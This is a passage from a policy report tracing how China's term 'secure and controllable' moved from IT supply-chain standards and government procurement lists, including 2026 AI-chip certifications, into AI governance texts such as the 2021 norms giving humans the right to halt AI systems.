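- Product selection. Users can choose products independently, and the supplier does not exploit their dependence, for example by withholding reasonable security support, forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply.

This matches Zhao's 2016 account closely enough to count as the CAC's view and not just the committee's. The same points appear in the 2020 review measures, which require operators to get suppliers to promise not to illegally take data or manipulate customers' equipment, and not to cut off supply or necessary support without good reason.

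The right to product selection is close to the supply reading, except that the definition does not specify the supplier's nationality. A Chinese software company that forces an unwanted update on a Chinese hospital violates the standard just as an American company would.

Neither reading alone accounts for the right to product control. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner from a Chinese manufacturer, with only Chinese parts, so nobody abroad can cut off the supply. The scanner does what the staff tell it to do, and they can switch it off at any time. But the manufacturer has kept a way to lock the machine over the internet, and uses it in a dispute over an unpaid bill. The scanner is therefore not controllable under the official definition. An inspector concerned only with foreign suppliers would have found nothing wrong, and one who had only watched the staff use the scanner might also have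 missed the problem.

The user's control over the device is therefore a third element. It overlaps with the supply reading when the supplier is foreign, and with the system reading because people cannot direct a machine that someone else has locked. In 2025 the CAC asked Nvidia whether its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, and these questions are easiest to understand as being about the user's control.

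The definition still leaves out much of what an AI researcher would mean by control. Each of the three rights protects against a supplier acting without permission. If an unintended fault made a machine ignore its user's instructions, the right to product control would be intact, because the supplier had not manipulated the machine. The standard does require the product itself to handle data and control as the supplier claims. Checking this would help expose hidden functions, but it would not test whether the product stays under human direction in unfamiliar situations.

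The standard's three rights protect users from their suppliers but not from the Chinese state. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies in lawful investigations and in protecting national security.

### How an operating system gets a score

The standard has five parts. The first sets out general principles, and the others cover processors (*GB/T 36630.2-2018*), operating systems (*GB/T 36630.3-2018*), office software (*GB/T 36630.4-2018*) and general-purpose computers (*GB/T 36630.5-2018*). The market regulator and the national standards administration issued all five parts on 17 September 2018, and the parts took effect on 1 April 2019. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so companies do not have to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it.

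An evaluation starts when a user of the product applies for one. The evaluators ask the supplier for samples, documents and other evidence, check that these are complete, and form a team. They then decide on their methods and timetable, carry out the work on site, and analyse the results to produce a score.

For some products, evaluators first check a priority item. A product that fails it scores zero, and the evaluation stops. The priority item for processors requires the supplier to lawfully own, or have the right to use, the intellectual property in the chip. The general principles give the example of a processor that fails because a court has found that it infringes someone's rights and the supplier has not properly dealt with the matter.

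Operating systems have no priority item, so the evaluators begin with the eight general indicators. In this table, the first four concern research, development and production, the next two concern the supply chain, and the last two concern operation and maintenance.

| Indicator | What the evaluators look at |
|---|---|
| Transparency of design and implementation | Presumably how much source code and design material the supplier lets them examine |
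| Reproducibility | Presumably whether they can rebuild the product from that material |
| Ability to develop key technology | Presumably whether the supplier can develop and repair the core of the system itself |
| Fit with the security ecosystem | Presumably how well the system works with other security products and requirements |
| Continuous supply | Product supply, the supplier's core team and how it manages deliveries |
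| Supply-chain support | Whether core components are themselves controllable, whether each link is traceable, and how stable the chain is |
| Service support | Whether service is timely, properly run and likely to last |
| Data handling | How the supplier collects, sends, stores, processes, uses and destroys customers' data |

"Reproducibility" seems to mean that evaluators could rebuild the product from its code and compare the result with the copy on the customer's computer, at least for that version. If so, it adds a step that was missing from the bank rules.

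A product's score depends heavily on judgement and on the weight of each indicator. In a hypothetical case, each of the eight indicators is worth 12.5 points out of 100. A foreign operating system earns full marks for key technology, fit, service and data handling. It earns half marks on the two supply indicators, because its home government might restrict exports, and nothing for transparency or reproducibility, because the supplier keeps its code secret. Its score is 62.5. If the supplier lets the evaluators read the code and rebuild the product, the score rises to 87.5. But if the two supply indicators together account for half of all points, the product scores only 75 even with that access.

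An operating system could in theory score well on *anquan kekong* and still be easy for criminals to break into. In the introduction to the operating-system part, the drafters explain that the evaluation does not cover the product's security functions or performance, which other standards cover. The parts for other products have the same limit. The phrase in the official English title, "controllability evaluation index for security", describes what evaluators measure better than the usual translation, "secure and controllable".

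### Could a foreign product score well?

Around the time the Cybersecurity Law took effect, the CAC said in a statement that the law "does not restrict foreign companies or their technology and products", according to Shine, a Shanghai news site. The standard's general principles likewise call for "objective and non-discriminatory" indicators and the same scoring rules for similar products.

The text gives this claim some support. The bank catalogue called for Chinese-held rights, but the 2018 standard only requires a processor supplier to own or use its intellectual property lawfully, "in accordance with national laws and policy requirements". Intel owns its designs and could presumably meet this, although "policy requirements" is vague enough to allow unexpected demands. The part on general-purpose computers also covers servers with x86, Power and ARM processors, all of which originated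 abroad.

The test of lawful use also suited some of the Chinese companies that helped to write it. The named drafters of the processor part include Hygon, whose chips came from a joint venture with the American company AMD, and Huaxintong, a joint venture with Qualcomm. Their products might also have failed a rule that required every design to be Chinese from the start. The state of the Chinese chip industry may therefore explain the softer ownership test as much as foreign complaints do.

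Foreign companies had some access to the process. SC Magazine, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that China had let Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and IBM join TC260. In the same article, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations said that "secure and controllable" had generally referred to Chinese intellectual property. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Webster recalled Chinese analysts and officials contrasting "secure and controllable" systems with China's dependence on the eight American "guardian warriors". Foreign suppliers therefore had reason to doubt that a new definition would change how officials used the phrase.

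Foreign companies complained mainly about source code in 2016. Microsoft objected that sharing source code does not show a product to be secure and controllable: "It only proves there is source code" (Fortune, 2016). Intel argued that disclosure would hurt innovation and make products less secure (The Washington Times, 2016). The Washington Times also reports that dozens of Chinese companies, government agencies and security experts raised concerns.

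In its *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016), the European Union's business chamber in China responded to the drafts for processors, operating systems and office software. It asked the committee to remove the requirements on source code and on keeping data in China. It also asked whether the recommended standards would in practice become compulsory for state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

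The final general principles say that evaluators will not infringe the supplier's intellectual property, which partly addresses the worry about leaks. But transparency still counts towards an operating system's score, and a supplier with closed code would probably struggle to earn those points without showing at least some of it. Microsoft had already announced a "transparency center" where Chinese government programmers could test and analyse its products. In May 2017 it went further with a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, which let officials manage updates and the data the system sends back, and use their own encryption. Those changes fit the rights to data control and product control well, and suggest that a foreign supplier could meet much of the definition if it was willing to build a product around it.

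The supply requirement is harder to meet. Evaluators ask whether a supplier can keep delivering, and an American company cannot promise to ignore an order from its own government. The same reasoning counts against a Chinese computer maker that relies on American processors, since core components must be controllable too. So although the standard does not consider nationality when it assesses supply, it is likely to put American technology at a disadvantage. This is not necessarily unfair, because a customer whose equipment has to run for ten years would be foolish to ignore export controls, and the ZTE case had shown that the risk was real.

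Other features of the process look more like protection for Chinese industry. The named drafters of the product parts are Chinese research institutes, state testing bodies, universities and companies, including Kingsoft for office software and Huawei and Lenovo for computers. Many of them sell, or want to sell, products that evaluators would score. In the introductions, the drafters also list the healthy and rapid development of each industry as an aim. USITO was therefore partly right when it complained in 2016 that mostly Chinese agencies and firms were setting the rules behind closed doors, although some foreign companies had seats on the committee.

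Two years before the final standard, the US-China Business Council's *Technology Security and IT in China Benchmarking and Best Practices* (2016) took a harsher view, describing "secure and controllable" as an ambiguous label for the domestic products that the government was promoting. That would be too strong a description of the 2018 text, because a foreign product could earn a respectable score under it. It is more accurate as a prediction of how Chinese buyers would behave, since an official who wants a domestic product can ask for *zizhu kekong* instead.

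CIIPA, a Beijing industry alliance for protecting critical infrastructure, has since drawn on the standard's general principles in *Autonomous and controllable cybersecurity technology* (2024), a draft guideline for testing whether software is *zizhu kekong*. The alliance issued the final version in June 2025. The tests take place on a cyber range, a closed network where engineers can try out software and attacks without endangering real systems.

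## Government purchasing lists for "secure and reliable" products

Buyers may ignore a recommended standard such as GB/T 36630. But since the end of 2023, officials who buy computers for Chinese government offices have had to ask for processors and operating systems that have passed a state test and earned the label "secure and reliable" (安全可靠, *anquan kekao*). In May 2026 the testers announced their first certificates for AI chips. This extended the old rules about foreign supply directly to AI hardware.

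### Who has to buy, and by when

These purchases are part of Xinchuang (信创), a programme whose name is short for "information technology application innovation". Much of it involves replacing existing products rather than innovating. According to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*, Xinchuang covers government agencies, central state-owned enterprises and some other bodies, and it used to concentrate on replacing Intel and AMD processors and Oracle databases.

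People in the industry use "2+8+N" to describe the order in which sectors replace their technology. The 2 are the Party and the government, which went first. The 8 are finance, telecoms, electricity, oil, transport, aerospace, education and health care, and N is everyone else. Starting with offices makes practical sense because a word processor crash does much less harm than a failed replacement in a power company's control room, which could black out a city.

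The deadlines come from internal orders, so outsiders know them second-hand. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that the Party's Central Office had ordered government offices and public institutions to remove foreign hardware and software within three years: 30% in 2020, 50% in 2021 and the remaining 20% in 2022. Ministries were still writing rules about the processors in new office computers at the end of 2023, which suggests that many offices had not finished.

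The key order for state-owned companies is Document 79 of 2022. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) describes it as setting an explicit 2027 deadline for ending dependence on Western information and communications technology. The *Wall Street Journal* gave a narrower account in March 2024. It reported that the commission supervising state-owned companies issued the order in September 2022 and told companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. Officials showed the order to senior managers but did not let them make copies.

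Summaries that Chinese stockbrokers circulated are narrower still. In these, companies must replace all office systems, such as email, but replace management systems only where they should and production systems only where they can. The accounts largely agree on the date, but much less on what companies must replace by then. For example, at the end of 2027 a state-owned oil company might use Chinese email and accounting software but still run one refinery on a foreign control system that nobody in China can match. It would have met the deadline in the brokers' version but missed it in ITIF's.

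### How a product gets onto the list

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center leads the testing and announces the results jointly with the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center. The former was already interested in where products came from by December 2017, when it published the third version of *信息技术产品自主原创测评业务白皮书*, a guide to its test for "independent and original" (自主原创) IT products.

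Makers choose whether to submit a product, according to an anonymous source whom Tom's Hardware cites from the *South China Morning Post*. The testers then apply a numbered set of requirements. The AI chips of May 2026 had to meet version 3.0. Tao Ran (2026), in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, describes what version 4.0 covers at the highest grade:

- whether the maker completed the key steps of design, development and production inside China;
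- whether it holds its intellectual property lawfully;
- whether it can keep supplying the product;
- whether it has disclosed the risks it knows about;
- how it maintains the product after sale.

Most of this resembles GB/T 36630, but the first item is new. Intel can show that it owns its designs, but not that it drew them up in China.

There are three grades, and Level III is the highest. A certificate lasts three years. The testers publish the grade without a score or an explanation, so it is hard to tell how much more a maker has to prove at each level. In the commentator Tao's reading of the market, Level II is enough for an AI chip to be used in settings with sensitive data, such as financial risk control and government language models. Tao also thinks Xinchuang buyers are starting to compare grades instead of just checking whether a product is listed, but warns that a high grade does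 not make a chip competitive. The grade also doesn't show how fast a chip runs.

The first list came out on 26 December 2023 and covered processors, operating systems and centralised databases (Hsiao, *China unveiled secure list of CPU, OS, DMBS*). AI chips followed on 26 May 2026, according to Li's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (2026). The September 2026 results also included two printer controller chips (中金在线, *通过国家级安全可靠测评 奔图科技加速信创国产替代进程*, 2026) and a new version of the Kylin server operating system (中华网, *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定*, 2026).

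| Announcement | Approved products | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2023 (No. 1 of 2023) | 18 processors, by the *Financial Times*'s count, plus operating systems and databases | Not broken down here |
| 26 May 2026 (No. 2 of 2026) | Nine AI chips from seven makers, among other products | All nine AI chips at Level I |
| 20 September 2026 (No. 3 of 2026) | Seven general processors and two AI chips, by Tao's account | Processors: three at Level III, four at Level II. AI chips: one at Level II, one at Level I |
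| Same announcement | Kylin server system V11 SP1 and two Pantum printer controller chips | Kylin at Level II, both printer chips at Level I |

At least eleven AI chips had been approved by the autumn of 2026. Printer chips are relevant to a national security test because a printer's controller handles every page an office prints, including secret ones.

### Intel, AMD and Windows

In December 2023, the finance and industry ministries issued purchasing standards for seven kinds of product, including desktops, laptops, servers and operating systems. The testers published their first list of approved products the same day. The standards required party and government offices from township level up to specify tested processors and operating systems when they bought desktops or laptops. In March 2024, the purchasing centre for central government bodies updated its standard configurations to match.

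A hypothetical county tax office wants to buy 200 desktops. Its tender must require a processor and an operating system that meet the "secure and reliable" requirements. One bidder offers fast, cheap machines with Intel processors and Windows. Another offers slower machines with Loongson processors and Kylin, both Chinese. Only the second bidder can truthfully promise to meet the requirements, so it wins. No official has banned Intel, and the office may keep the Intel machines it already owns, but it can't write a tender that new Intel machines would satisfy.

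Reuters checked the three lists of December 2023 and found only Chinese companies on them. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that officials had begun to follow the standards, and that China had provided 27% of Intel's sales in 2023 and 15% of AMD's. Those sales include computers for households and private companies, which the standards do not cover, so the two companies stood to lose far less than these shares from this rule alone.

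*操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）* (2023), the standard for operating systems, consists mostly of ordinary requirements from the ministries, such as support for multi-core processors and power saving. But an operating system must also run on five families of processor (ARM, LoongArch, MIPS, SW64 and x86), each with its own instruction set, the basic commands that a chip understands. This requirement is harder for Microsoft to meet, because Windows runs on x86 and ARM but not on LoongArch or SW64, which are Chinese.

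In the final text, the ministries added a note that buyers may specify which of the five they need, so this requirement need not exclude Windows. Windows is excluded because it lacks a certificate. Microsoft made a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, but the 2023 list still did not include Windows.

The five families also include x86, the instruction set that Intel invented and AMD shares. Two Chinese companies, Hygon and Zhaoxin, make x86 processors. The ministries evidently accepted an American architecture in government offices, provided that a Chinese company had made the chip.

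Under the August 2023 draft of the operating-system standard, suppliers can normally submit a written promise instead of a test report when they bid. Buyers check the product against the contract on delivery and may hire an outside tester if necessary. They may also add their own requirements, but these can't go beyond what they need.

### AI processors join the lists

AI processors first appeared on an official purchasing list in December 2025, when the industry ministry added chips from Huawei and Cambricon to its list of approved suppliers, which is separate from the list the testers publish. Agarwal's *China turns to domestic AI chips* reports the addition, citing the *Financial Times*. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* places the decision shortly before 8 December, when Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. If so,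 the ministry was not reacting to Washington's announcement, though it may well have anticipated it.

The testers' own AI category followed five months later. The nine chips of May 2026 were:

- Huawei's Ascend 310 and Ascend 910
- Alibaba's Zhenwu M530 and Zhenwu M890
- Biren's 166
- Hygon's DCU-3G
- Iluvatar CoreX's KCC-V100X
- MetaX's MXC600
- Moore Threads' PH100

Cambricon was missing from the May list, although it had been on the ministry's list in December and aimed to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Testing is voluntary, so its absence does not show that it failed. Kunlunxin, a chip company that grew out of Baidu, was also missing in May, but its M100 passed at Level I in September. In the same round, Huawei's Ascend 950 became one of the early AI chips to pass at Level II.

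Buyers' obligations are less clear for AI chips than for desktops. Tom's Hardware calls the May certificates a "de facto procurement catalog" for government agencies, central state-owned enterprises and other Xinchuang buyers, and DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* likewise treats them as an extension of Xinchuang purchasing to AI computing. The words "de facto" matter because a township office has a written duty to ask for a tested processor in its next laptop, while the press reports on AI chips mention no such duty, quota or date. Even so, a ministry that wants a server for its own language model would take a risk by buying an unlisted chip.

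The lists do not apply to purchases by private companies, but the government has other ways to influence them. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes energy subsidies for data centres that use domestic chips, which need more power to do the same work. It judged that those chips were worse and less plentiful than Western ones.

The shortage shows a weakness in testing products one at a time. According to Tom's Hardware, all seven makers on the May list compete for limited production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. A ministry might have nine approved chips to choose from and still wait a long time for any of them. A problem at SMIC, such as a foreign company no longer servicing its machines, could disrupt the supply of all nine at once, however well each maker had scored on continuity.

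Officials want the state and the bodies close to it to control hardware and basic software, so that a foreign company or government cannot withhold these products or tamper with them. Buyers can check a product by comparing its certificate with the model number on the box. "Controllable" here refers almost entirely to control of supply, although testers also consider security and known risks. The certificate covers only the chip, so it would stay valid even if an AI model running on that chip failed to stop when instructed.

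### What counts as indigenous

The lists depend on someone being able to tell a Chinese product from a foreign one. In *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive*, Ding (2023), a political scientist at George Washington University, questions how easily this can be done, pointing out that Chinese officials and scholars have never settled what *zizhu* means in "indigenous innovation". It can mean doing without foreign suppliers or, more broadly, include adapting imported technology. When asked in 2006 how to translate the whole phrase, a senior science official recommended just "innovation".

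The companies are also hard to classify. Ding borrows the term "hybrid" from the political scientist Douglas Fuller for companies that have their headquarters and main business in China but depend on foreign investment and foreign leaders. SMIC, for example, was founded by an American citizen, led mostly by Taiwanese engineers, and partly funded by Silicon Valley investors. Chinese officials rely on such companies to reach their targets but do not entirely trust them.

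This makes national percentages hard to interpret. A widely cited target was for China to produce 70% of the chips it used by 2025, but production in China includes chips from factories that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own there. For example, if China used 100 chips, imported 30 from foreign companies and made 70 at home, including 30 in foreign-owned factories, it would meet the target even though foreign companies supplied 60 of the 100.

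Purchases are also a poor guide to use, since a government office could buy only approved laptops and leave some of them unused. Ding quotes a Chinese investor, Liu Kai, who thinks employees' habits matter a great deal for software, while hardware buyers have firmer targets. In a 2021 survey of people working in computer vision in China, over 70% used PyTorch, a programming framework from Facebook, and only 6.5% had used a Chinese one.

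The "secure and reliable" tests avoid part of Ding's problem because testers judge individual products and do not need a national percentage. They still have to decide how to treat products with foreign origins, such as Hygon's C86-4G, which passed at Level II in September 2026. Hygon is a Chinese company, but its processors use the x86 instruction set and descend from a design that AMD licensed to joint ventures with Hygon in 2016, so the chip's design is at least partly American in origin.

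But if the worry is that a foreign government might cut off supply, how a supplier has fared under sanctions is better evidence than where its technology came from. In June 2019 the US government put Hygon and its joint ventures with AMD on a trade blacklist, and AMD had already said it would not hand over newer designs. Hygon kept developing processors from the designs it had. Xinchuang is meant to prepare for roughly this kind of emergency, and Hygon got through it, although it still needs a factory to make its chips and the factory still needs equipment. Ding's objection is somewhat weaker on this narrower question, because officials can find out whether a particular supplier would survive a particular sanction without first deciding whether its technology counts as Chinese.

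It is uncertain whether the testers reason this way. Tao questions whether Hygon's licensed x86 technology could pass Level III, which examines domestic design and production more closely, and raises a similar doubt about Zhaoxin, whose KH-50000 server processor also passed at Level II, as the company announced in 美通社's *兆芯开胜KH-50000服务器CPU成功通过国家安全可靠Ⅱ级测评* (2026). The Level III results don't clearly show that the testers mark down foreign architectures. Two of the three processors at that level came from Loongson, which has its own instruction set, but the third was Huawei's Kunpeng 950, and the Kunpeng line uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company. Huawei's Kirin 9001X, a personal computer chip from the same Arm family, got only Level II. Tao guesses that Huawei put more effort into getting its server chip through the test.

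## How the phrase entered AI policy, 2017 to 2021

"Controllable" entered China's policy on AI itself in July 2017, long before AI chips reached the state purchasing lists in December 2025. It appeared in the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, a strategy that runs to 2030. Xi used the word when he spoke about AI to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, in October 2018, and it appeared again in governance principles of June 2019 and ethical norms of September 2021. In these four texts, officials and their advisers nearly always used it when discussing the risks of AI, and never used it for chips.

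### The science ministry and its experts

The State Council issued the plan, and the Ministry of Science and Technology was responsible for carrying it out. Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister there, explained the plan's importance in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). The ministry's office for implementing the plan set up an expert committee on AI governance, which wrote the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms. Gao Wen, the Peking University professor who lectured at the 2018 session, sat on a separate advisory committee for the plan.

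With the earlier rules, the CBRC wanted banks to keep running if a supplier withdrew, and the CAC wanted to stop suppliers from spying on their customers or cutting them off. The science ministry, by contrast, had to help build an industry. The plan called for China's core AI industry to grow to more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion) by 2030. The ministry's worry was that AI that leaked people's data or caused car crashes could turn the public against that effort.

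The ministry did not supervise banks or run security reviews of their equipment. Neither it nor its committee had an obvious way to turn a principle into a test that products had to pass.

### How often the word appears, and next to what

The table counts *kekong* in the Chinese texts, including the short release notices that came with the 2019 and 2021 documents. For the 2018 session, it counts "controllable" in an English translation of the official account.

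| Text | Total uses | Next to risk, ethics or supervision | Next to chips, platforms or core technology | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan, 2017 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Politburo session, 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance principles, 2019 | 5 (3 in the text, 2 in the notice) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | 3 (2 in the text, 1 in the notice) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

*Zizhu kekong*, the usual phrase for technology that China can supply for itself, does not appear in any of the three Chinese texts. Leaders could have used it for AI, as a Politburo session did in April 2025 when it called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software. *Zizhu* on its own appears often in the 2017 plan, mostly to describe machines that act or learn by themselves, though in one passage on self-driving vehicles it means "China's own".

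### The 2017 plan

The phrase first appears in the Chinese text of the plan at the end of a paragraph on uncertainty. The State Council warned that AI could change the structure of employment, strain law and social ethics, invade privacy and upset the norms of international relations. It said China therefore had to ensure that AI developed in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way (安全、可靠、可控). Chinese leaders still use this three-part formula.

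The second use is harder to classify. In a passage on long-term research, the State Council wanted China to lead in theory, occupy the "commanding heights" in technology, and keep applications *anquan kekong*. The sentence is partly about international competition, but "controllable" describes the applications, not the technology China was competing to develop.

The third is in a section on supervision, which begins with AI's effects on national security and state secrets. The State Council then told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and to keep the development of AI "within a secure and controllable range" (安全可控范围内). It also wanted methods for testing AI products for risk, uncertainty and explainability, a shared testing platform, and a safety certification system. Most of these tests would require an inspector to run the AI.

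DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders the same word, *anquan*, as "safe" in the first passage and "secure" in the other two. An English reader could easily conclude that the State Council had shifted its concern from accidents to foreign suppliers.

The State Council worried about foreign technology in the plan. It admitted a large gap in high-end chips, key equipment and software, and called for breakthroughs in graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, but it did not describe any of these as controllable. It also encouraged foreign AI companies to open research centres in China and Chinese companies to buy businesses abroad. This openness was easier to maintain then, nine months before the United States banned chip sales to ZTE.

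The State Council's plan hardly mentions loss of control. The closest it comes is one phrase, "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which it lists as a topic to study with other countries but does not explain. In Marxist writing, which Chinese officials have to study, alienation means that something people have made comes to dominate them, so the phrase could refer to machines escaping human direction.

### The 2018 Politburo session

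At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures, the leader makes a speech, and official media publish an account of it. The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina quotes, has written that leaders also use these sessions to send signals to lower officials. The wording of the published account is therefore worth reading closely.

In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), "controllable" appears once, near the end, where Xi called for more analysis and prevention of AI's potential risks, for protection of the people's interests and national security, and for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then turned directly to research on legal, ethical and social issues. He had addressed foreign dependence several paragraphs earlier, in a passage on research, where he wanted "critical and core AI technologies" to be "firmly grasped in our own hands".

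So Xi had both concerns and used different words for them. The ZTE ban was only six months old, and if "controllable" had been his term for secure supply, the passage on core technologies would have been the natural place to use it. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the system reading, because "national security" appears right beside "controllable" and could easily include interference by a foreign supplier.

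Foreign readers might well have missed the difference. The *South China Morning Post* report *Develop and control* opened by saying that China must "develop, control and use" AI, and it mentioned the firm grasp of core technologies just below the headline. In that context, "control" sounds like a country's hold on a technology.

### The 2019 principles

The expert committee made "secure and controllable" the fifth of its eight principles. According to the Chinese text, AI systems should keep improving in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability (可控性), and should gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. The committee also wanted AI to be more robust and harder to interfere with, and China to develop the capacity to assess and manage AI safety.

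A model can be explainable, traceable and auditable regardless of the nationality of the company that made it. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading model misses a tumour. If the model is explainable, a doctor can find out which parts of the image led to the result. If it is traceable, the hospital can find out which version of the model read the scan and what data went into it. If it is auditable, an outsider can check the records to see whether it has missed tumours in other patients.

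The committee did not explain controllability. The word appears both in the heading and in the list of qualities under it, so the definition is partly circular. Controllability most naturally means that the doctor can overrule the model and the hospital can correct the model or switch it off.

Nine months earlier, the government had issued GB/T 36630, which defines *anquan kekong* by a user's rights against a supplier. The committee could have adopted this official security definition, but its principles use the same four characters without mentioning suppliers. Both texts include "transparency", though in the principles it is part of a list about understanding and supervising AI.

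Two other passages support the system reading. In the seventh principle, the committee encouraged international cooperation, and in the eighth it called for continued research into the risks of future "more advanced AI", so that AI would always develop in a way that benefits humanity.

The order of the three terms was apparently not yet fixed. It is "secure, reliable, controllable" in the preamble and "secure, controllable, reliable" in the release notice.

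### The right to halt an AI system

By 2021 the committee had dropped *anquan kekong* altogether and wrote *kekong kexin*, "controllable and trustworthy". This is where it came closest to saying what controllability means. The relevant clause, Article 3(4), is in the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), which CSET translated into English. It gives humans "fully autonomous decision-making rights" and these more specific ones:

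- to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides;
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
- to halt the operation of an AI system at any time.

The clause ends by requiring that AI is "always under human control". "Autonomous" here again translates *zizhu*, but now it means that people should be their own masters, rather than Chinese industry or machines.

CSET's translators wrote "terminate" for the last right, but the Chinese text of the norms uses 中止, which usually means to break off or suspend something, perhaps to resume it later. A right to suspend a faulty system requires a pause button and a safe way to restart, while a right to terminate could mean withdrawing the system for good.

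It is less clear who holds these rights. The committee wrote 人类, "humans" or "humankind", not "users". If a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, a customer can presumably ask for a human loan officer or stop using the system partway through. But it would be odd if any customer could switch off the system for everyone else, so the right to halt it must belong to the bank's staff, a regulator or both.

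Under Article 16, suppliers should give users a simple way to leave an AI mode. Under Article 17, suppliers should monitor their systems, guard against systemic failures and be ready at any time to help "relevant parties" intervene in accordance with the law. The article does not specify who these parties are.

CSET's editors point out that the committee set no penalties and did not say how anyone would enforce the norms. The bank in the example could therefore ignore them without breaking any rule in the document.

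The wording later moved into official reviews. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments issued a trial guideline on AI ethics reviews. The guideline and its earlier draft both include checks on how a system works. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists controllability and trustworthiness among the guideline's review criteria, and an article on the draft in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2025) mentions robust system design and continuous monitoring.

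### The four questions

| Text | What is to be controlled | By whom | Against what | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | The development of AI, and its applications | Mainly the government | Job losses, invasions of privacy, damage to social ethics | Tests and certification, all still to be created |
| 2018 session | AI | Not stated | "Potential risks", including those to national security | Not stated |
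| 2019 principles | AI systems | Not stated, apart from unnamed supervisors and auditors | Faults, interference and opaque systems | Audits and safety assessments, to be introduced gradually |
| 2021 norms | AI systems, including those in use | "Humans", with help from suppliers | Machines taking decisions away from people, and system failures | Monitoring by suppliers |

The first column changes more than the formula does. In two of the three uses in 2017, the *development* of AI should be controllable. This means government control over the course of a technology and an industry, which doesn't quite match either the supply reading or the system reading. A ministry could control development by licensing every laboratory and registering every product, and operators could still be unable to control individual systems. The committee first clearly asked for controllable systems in 2019, and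 first described something a person could do to one in 2021.

### Why Chinese researchers thought AI was hard to control

In June 2021 Zhang Bo, who headed Tsinghua University's AI institute, warned that existing algorithms are "very fragile" and become hazardous when the real situation differs greatly from their training (Cheng 2021, *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say*). A self-driving car learns from examples, but its makers cannot simulate everything that might happen on a road. Zhang said the same weakness also leaves AI systems open to attack.

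Testing can miss failures in unfamiliar situations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a self-driving car makes a mistake in 0.1% of familiar scenes and in 30% of scenes unlike anything in its training. If 1,000 of every 100,000 scenes are unfamiliar, the car will make about 99 mistakes in the familiar scenes and 300 in the others, or roughly 400 in all. A tester who tried only familiar scenes would have predicted 100. If testers can't foresee every unfamiliar scene, someone has to be able to take over when one occurs. This is a good practical argument for a right to intervene, even in a car made entirely in China.

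Other experts were considering artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. In July 2021 the government research institute CAICT and a laboratory of the online retailer JD.com published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends caution in AGI research. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) traces the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability" (不可控性) of a machine's autonomous consciousness. It proposes assessing such a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. Gao Wen, one of the co-authors, had lectured to the Politburo three years earlier.

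But the supply reading persisted in the same circles. The AGI paper came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on the "security and independent and controllable development" (安全与自主可控发展) of AI. Another paper from that project, *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Gao, Fu, Li and colleagues, 2021), appeared in the same journal issue. It calls it urgent to end China's systematic dependence on foreign technology, and reports that Chinese chip manufacturing was two generations behind and that most companies still used foreign open-source tools to build AI.

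Gao, Fu and colleagues also write of "uncontrollability", using the same Chinese noun to refer to the supply chain. When they discuss bringing in core AI technology, they complain that China lacks standards for judging whether products are *anquan kekong*. Officials had discussed imported computers in similar terms in 2003. A reader of that issue could find the same word applied to both a conscious machine and the lack of a chip factory.

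### Carried over, or only the same word?

By one account, officials carried the phrase over from information security, and the dates are consistent with this. The State Council had used *anquan kekong* for IT equipment in 2012, five years before it used the phrase for AI, and the CAC's trial measures on "secure and controllable" network products came out two months before the AI plan. The plan's drafters must have known the phrase, and two of the plan's three uses of "controllable" are in this exact four-character form. Security officials also kept using it. A collection of Xi's statements on internet policy (Sichuan University, 2019) includes a 2019 instruction for national cybersecurity week to give equal weight to secure and controllable technology and to open innovation.

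The rival account is that the formula came from engineering and ethics and merely shares a word with the older policy. The evidence is mostly the terms and requirements that appear with the word. Explainability, robustness and traceability are common terms in AI research, and a right to halt a machine has no equivalent in the bank rules. The Chinese experts also knew the foreign literature. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) discusses ethical guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE and the European Union, and cites the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in California in January 2017. Its example of disputed control between people and machines is a 2019 airliner accident, apparently a Boeing 737 MAX crash, in which the pilots could not take back control from a faulty automatic system.

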